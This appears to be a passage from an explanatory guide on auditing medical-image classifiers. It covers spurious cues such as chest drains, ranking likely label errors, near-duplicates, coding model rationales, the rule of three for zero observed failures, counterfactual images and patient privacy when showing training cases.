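Even a gap this large doesn't prove that the drains caused it. Patients with drains are often sicker, and staff may X-ray them in bed with a portable machine. The team can choose from three kinds of test.

| Test | What the team does | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Removes the drain from the image and compares the effect with that of removing a patch of the same size elsewhere | Traces of the edit may change the score |
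| Comparing subgroups | Compares patients with and without drains who have similar illnesses and the same type of film | The groups may differ in ways that nobody recorded |
| Retraining | Trains the model again without the suspect cases and compares it with models trained without the same number of random cases | Two training runs can differ by chance |

Innani and colleagues warn that covering part of a pathology slide with a solid colour distorts the result because the covered area doesn't look like tissue. Even a realistic edit shows only whether the edited feature changes the prediction, so a clinician still has to judge whether the model should use it.

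Retraining the model without suspect cases can show where it learned to rely on drains, but this usually requires the vendor's help. The suspect cases might be training films that show a drain and a fully expanded lung but are labelled "pneumothorax". If removing these films makes false alarms much rarer, the team has found a source of the fault and a way to reduce it. If not, the model may have learned this reliance from correctly labelled films, since drains and pneumothoraces often occur together.

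### Finding wrong labels

Some apparent model errors are label errors. Chapagai and colleagues suspect that some of the false alarms at the hospital that supplied their training data were real findings missing from the labels. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists make errors in 3–5% of their daily work and that readers disagree nearly 25% of the time in some tasks.

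Nobody can recheck every label in a large archive, so researchers look for ways to rank cases by how likely their labels are to be wrong. In *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value*, Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) tested one such ranking with radiologists. A program adds training cases one at a time in many random orders and records how much each addition changes the model's accuracy on separate images. A case's Shapley value is the average change from adding it. Influence scores estimate the effect of removing a case from the complete training set.

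The researchers calculated these values for 2,000 films from ChestX-ray14, using a logistic regression that predicted pneumonia from a trained network's embeddings. Three radiologists then relabelled 300 of the films. A majority judged the original label wrong for 65 of the 100 films with the lowest values, compared with 20 of 100 random films. Starting with the lowest values therefore found more than three times as many wrong labels for the same amount of reading. Retraining the model without low-value films improved its accuracy.

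The ranking also missed some wrong labels, since 22 of the 100 films with the highest values had been wrongly labelled as pneumonia. All 22 showed some abnormality, and Tang and colleagues suggest they were useful because the training data contained few real pneumonias. A low value doesn't prove that a label is wrong either, since 41.5% of the films had values below zero. The test labels came from the same unreliable collection, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the radiologists' count.

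An audit team can also rank training cases by influence score. Koh and Liang measured each case's influence on itself, which estimates how much worse the model would fit that case if it had not trained on it. A wrongly labelled film tends to score high because similar films have a different label, so the model can learn the wrong label only from the film itself. In their test on spam email, checking the highest-scoring cases first repaired the data faster than checking those with the largest loss first or checking at random. But *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that outliers also score high, so a team that automatically deleted the highest-scoring cases could lose its only examples of a rare disease.

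Tests on simple images can make these methods look better than they are. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) deliberately reversed some labels and ranked training cases by how much they contributed to the model's errors. With handwritten digits, one cut-off flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the right ones. With chest radiographs, the scores of right and wrong labels overlapped much more. For one misclassified radiograph, only three of the ten most harmful training images had reversed labels, and some of the others showed odd patterns or artefacts.

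Real label errors may be even harder to find. *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) had 933 people with medical knowledge check a public collection of 16,577 skin photographs from online atlases. After combining the votes and having experts review a sample, the researchers estimated that 32% of the labels were clearly wrong. Three automatic methods for finding those labels had AUCs of 0.48 to 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The collection covers 114 diseases, many of which look alike, whereas Tang and colleagues' radiologists judged only whether a film showed pneumonia. An audit team should therefore recheck a random sample as well as the top of the ranking, to see whether the ranking works on the team's own data.

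### Duplicates, missing groups and hospital marks

If a test image also appears in the training data, the model may get it right from memory, which inflates its test accuracy. An audit team can see this immediately if it retrieves the nearest training case and finds the same photograph. Gröger and colleagues classed 21% of the skin photographs in their benchmark as near-duplicates. They retrieved each image's nearest neighbour, asked people whether the two were near-duplicates, and repeated the search for the images that had a match. This needs at most two judgments per image, or about 33,000 in total, compared with about 137 million for checking every pair. It can miss a duplicate if the embedding places an unrelated image closer. Automatic methods had particular trouble when one photograph was an enlarged part of another.

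An audit team can also use retrieved cases to spot groups of patients who may be underrepresented in the archive. If the five nearest cases to a misclassified child are all adults, the archive may contain few children, or the embedding may only weakly reflect age. Counting the children in the training records shows which explanation is more likely.

The team can also record which hospital supplied each neighbour. If one hospital provided 10% of the archive but 80% of the neighbours of the false alarms, the team should look for something distinctive about its films, such as a side marker or a scanner setting. The pattern may also arise because that hospital treats different patients, so the team would still need an editing test.

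### How to code and count rationales

To compare hundreds of rationales, the team splits each one into separate claims. Two coders record which finding each claim is about, whether that finding is visible in the film, and whether it supports the diagnosis. They should code the same 50 rationales first and settle their disagreements before dividing up the rest.

An audit team needs separate codes for the overall quality of a rationale and for the errors in it. MDedge, a medical news site, reports on a study that compared a chatbot's clinical reasoning with that of physicians. The chatbot had an estimated 99% chance of a high score on a reasoning scale, compared with 76% for senior physicians and 56% for residents. But 13.8% of the chatbot's answers contained incorrect reasoning, compared with 12.5% for senior physicians and 2.8% for residents. A team that recorded only the overall score would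 have ranked the residents last and missed that they made the fewest errors.

Suppose that 88 of the 100 rationales for the false alarms cite a lung edge and 3 mention a drain. The clinicians who described the films could see a possible lung edge in only 20 of those 88. In the other 68, the program cited a finding that the clinicians did not see, a serious fault that the hospital can report to the vendor.

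But the count doesn't show that lung edges caused the false alarms. A program that writes its rationale after the prediction may cite a lung edge only because textbooks do, so counting its reasons measures how often it writes each one. If the team removes the drain from the 62 films that have one and the false alarm disappears in 45, the drain was necessary for those 45 predictions, even if the rationales rarely mention it.

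The team should also code the rationales for correct detections, to see whether any stated reason is more common when the model is right.

### What can a team conclude from finding no failures?

Suppose the hospital corrects the model, and the team checks 300 randomly chosen cases without finding a single failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

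(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 cases and no failures, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to doctors and surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), for complications they had not yet seen. The rule works well for samples of more than 30. One failure would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

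The rule applies only to a random sample of the patients for whom the hospital uses the model. The 200 films in the audit above do not qualify, because the team deliberately chose them so that half were errors. The limit can also be much higher for a subgroup. If 15 of the 300 patients have emphysema, finding no failures among them is compatible with a failure rate of up to 18% in such patients.

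*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising evidence on harm, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked before accepting a count of zero. If the audit team's reviewers notice only half of all failures, the 1% limit applies only to those they can notice, and the limit for all failures is about 2%.

Reviewers can use a similar calculation to decide when to stop reading a ranked list. In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) used embeddings to rank the images in six skin collections by how likely they were to be irrelevant, duplicated or wrongly labelled. Three experts worked down the lists and stopped after 58 images or pairs in a row without a problem. If 5% of items had problems, a given run of 58 would be clean only about 5% of the time. However, a reviewer has many chances to meet such a run in a long list,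 and the researchers did not correct for this.

The experts found far fewer problems in these carefully assembled collections, with near-duplicates reaching 2–3% and label errors about 1% in two of them. The researchers removed duplicates but kept the doubtful labels, because their ranking tends to flag images that a nearest-neighbour classifier would get wrong. Removing those images would have unfairly raised the scores of similar models. An audit team faces the same problem if it uses a model's own embedding to clean that model's test data.

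### Are heat maps or confidence scores better warnings?

A hospital would also like a warning when the model makes an error, before anyone has confirmed the diagnosis. In tests by Chapagai and colleagues, heat maps barely improved error detection beyond what two simple measures of the model's confidence already provided. The first measure was the distance between the model's score and the cut-off for a positive finding, and the second was how closely the model's scores agreed for a film and its mirror image.

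The distance between a model's output and the cut-off separated correct from incorrect positive findings with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.69 across two models and three sites. The score for how concentrated the heat map was on the chest had an AUC of 0.48 to 0.62. Neither is a strong warning of an error, but the distance was more consistent and takes less computation.

The way one of the models produces its heat map helps explain the result. Before the program removes negative values, the map adds up to a fixed multiple of the class score minus a constant, so it spreads the score over the image without adding independent evidence that the score is right. A confident false alarm, like a correct finding, also tends to come from a strong signal in the chest.

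The study also found a fault that no picture would have revealed. At Stanford, this model detected less than 1% of cases of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 42% at the original hospital. It still ranked films with oedema above most others, so the main problem was a cut-off that didn't suit the new hospital. A team should check the cut-offs before looking for a visual cause.

The researchers did not test similar cases or written rationales, so conflicting similar cases might still warn of errors better than a heat map does. A hospital that wants to use cases or rationales should first check whether they help find errors that the model's confidence doesn't already flag.

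### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is an altered version of a patient's image that the model classifies differently. If the model classifies a mole as malignant but classifies a version with paler surrounding skin as benign, something in that change affected the classification.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used altered photographs to audit five programs that assess skin lesions, including two smartphone apps. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the final version as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023). For each program, the researchers trained image generators to turn a photograph into two versions, one that the program would rate as more benign and one that it would rate as more malignant. They designed the training to change only features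 that affected the program's answer.

Two dermatologists independently compared the paired images in random order, without knowing which program each pair came from or which version was which. They described the differences in their own words, and the researchers combined these notes across thousands of images. The most common difference was how dark the lesion was, which dermatologists also consider. But the programs also responded to hair, skin texture and the pinkness of the surrounding skin, and the same feature could make one program's answer more benign and another's more malignant.

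The researchers checked the result for pinkness by directly changing the colour of 20,260 images. The programs' answers moved in the directions that the paired images had suggested. The test also showed that counting how often a feature appears does not measure its effect. The dermatologists noted a pinker background most often for the program SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of its pairs, but the colour change had the largest effect on another program, DeepDerm, lowering its output by as much as 0.17.

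Training cases can help explain where such an association came from. Roxana Daneshjou, a co-author, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a program might link hair with melanoma because many melanomas in its training data were on hairy skin. An audit team with access to the data could check this by comparing how often hair appears in training images of melanomas and of harmless moles.

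The generator can introduce problems. DeGrave and colleagues found darker surrounding skin in many of the more malignant versions but could not tell whether the programs were responding to skin tone or to lighting, because the generators may change both together. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object more generally in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that this method uses one black box to explain another. An older type of generator they tested turned different patients' images into altered versions that looked very much alike.

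Their alternative, which doesn't need a generator, finds the most similar image that the model classifies as diseased and identifies the pixels that account for that classification. It then gradually shifts a small patch of the healthy-looking image towards those pixel values until the model's classification changes. This worked for 85% of brain scans and 67% of skin images within set limits on how much the image could change. The edited patch may not look like any real disease, but that can be useful in an audit because it shows that the model can classify an image as diseased when a doctor would not. Kelly and colleagues have yet to test whether clinicians find the images useful.

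### Who may see the training cases?

Showing a training case reveals one patient's data to someone who is usually treating another. Gröger and colleagues designed their checking procedure to run on site because clinics often cannot share their private collections or let them leave the building. Chapagai and colleagues worked under similar restrictions with the Vietnamese films in their study. They signed a data use agreement, processed the films only on their own computer and printed none of them in the paper.

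A small audit team can work under such an agreement more easily than hundreds of clinicians with a case display on every workstation. Even with names removed, a tattoo, an unusual implant or a rare disease combined with an exact age may still identify someone. A search that finds duplicate images could also match an unnamed film with a named copy in another archive.

Stronger anonymisation can remove evidence that the audit needs. Suppose a model learned to use a room label in the corner of its training films, and the display program blacks out all text to protect patients. The clinician then sees three films and cannot tell that they had labels. Removing dates can also hide whether a film was taken before or after treatment. The program could mark where it removed text and replace each date with the number of days since the drain went in. Auditors who suspect that the model uses a label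 would still need to see the original films.

Synthetic images avoid showing a real patient's film, but the model did not learn from them. Nobody can check a synthetic film's label against later scans, and the generator may leave out rare patients or small details. DeGrave and colleagues had to improve their generators to preserve fine details such as hair, which affected some of the programs. A generator can also reproduce a real training image almost exactly, so developers need to search synthetic images for near-copies before treating them as anonymous.

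A hospital that buys a model may have no right to see its training data. It can still retrieve neighbours from its own archive if the vendor supplies the embeddings. Those neighbours show which patients the model treats as similar, but not whether the training labels were right. To have the labels checked, the vendor could let an independent reviewer examine the original cases on its premises and report only totals, such as the number of neighbours with a drain. The reviewer should withhold very small totals, because a count of one might identify a patient.
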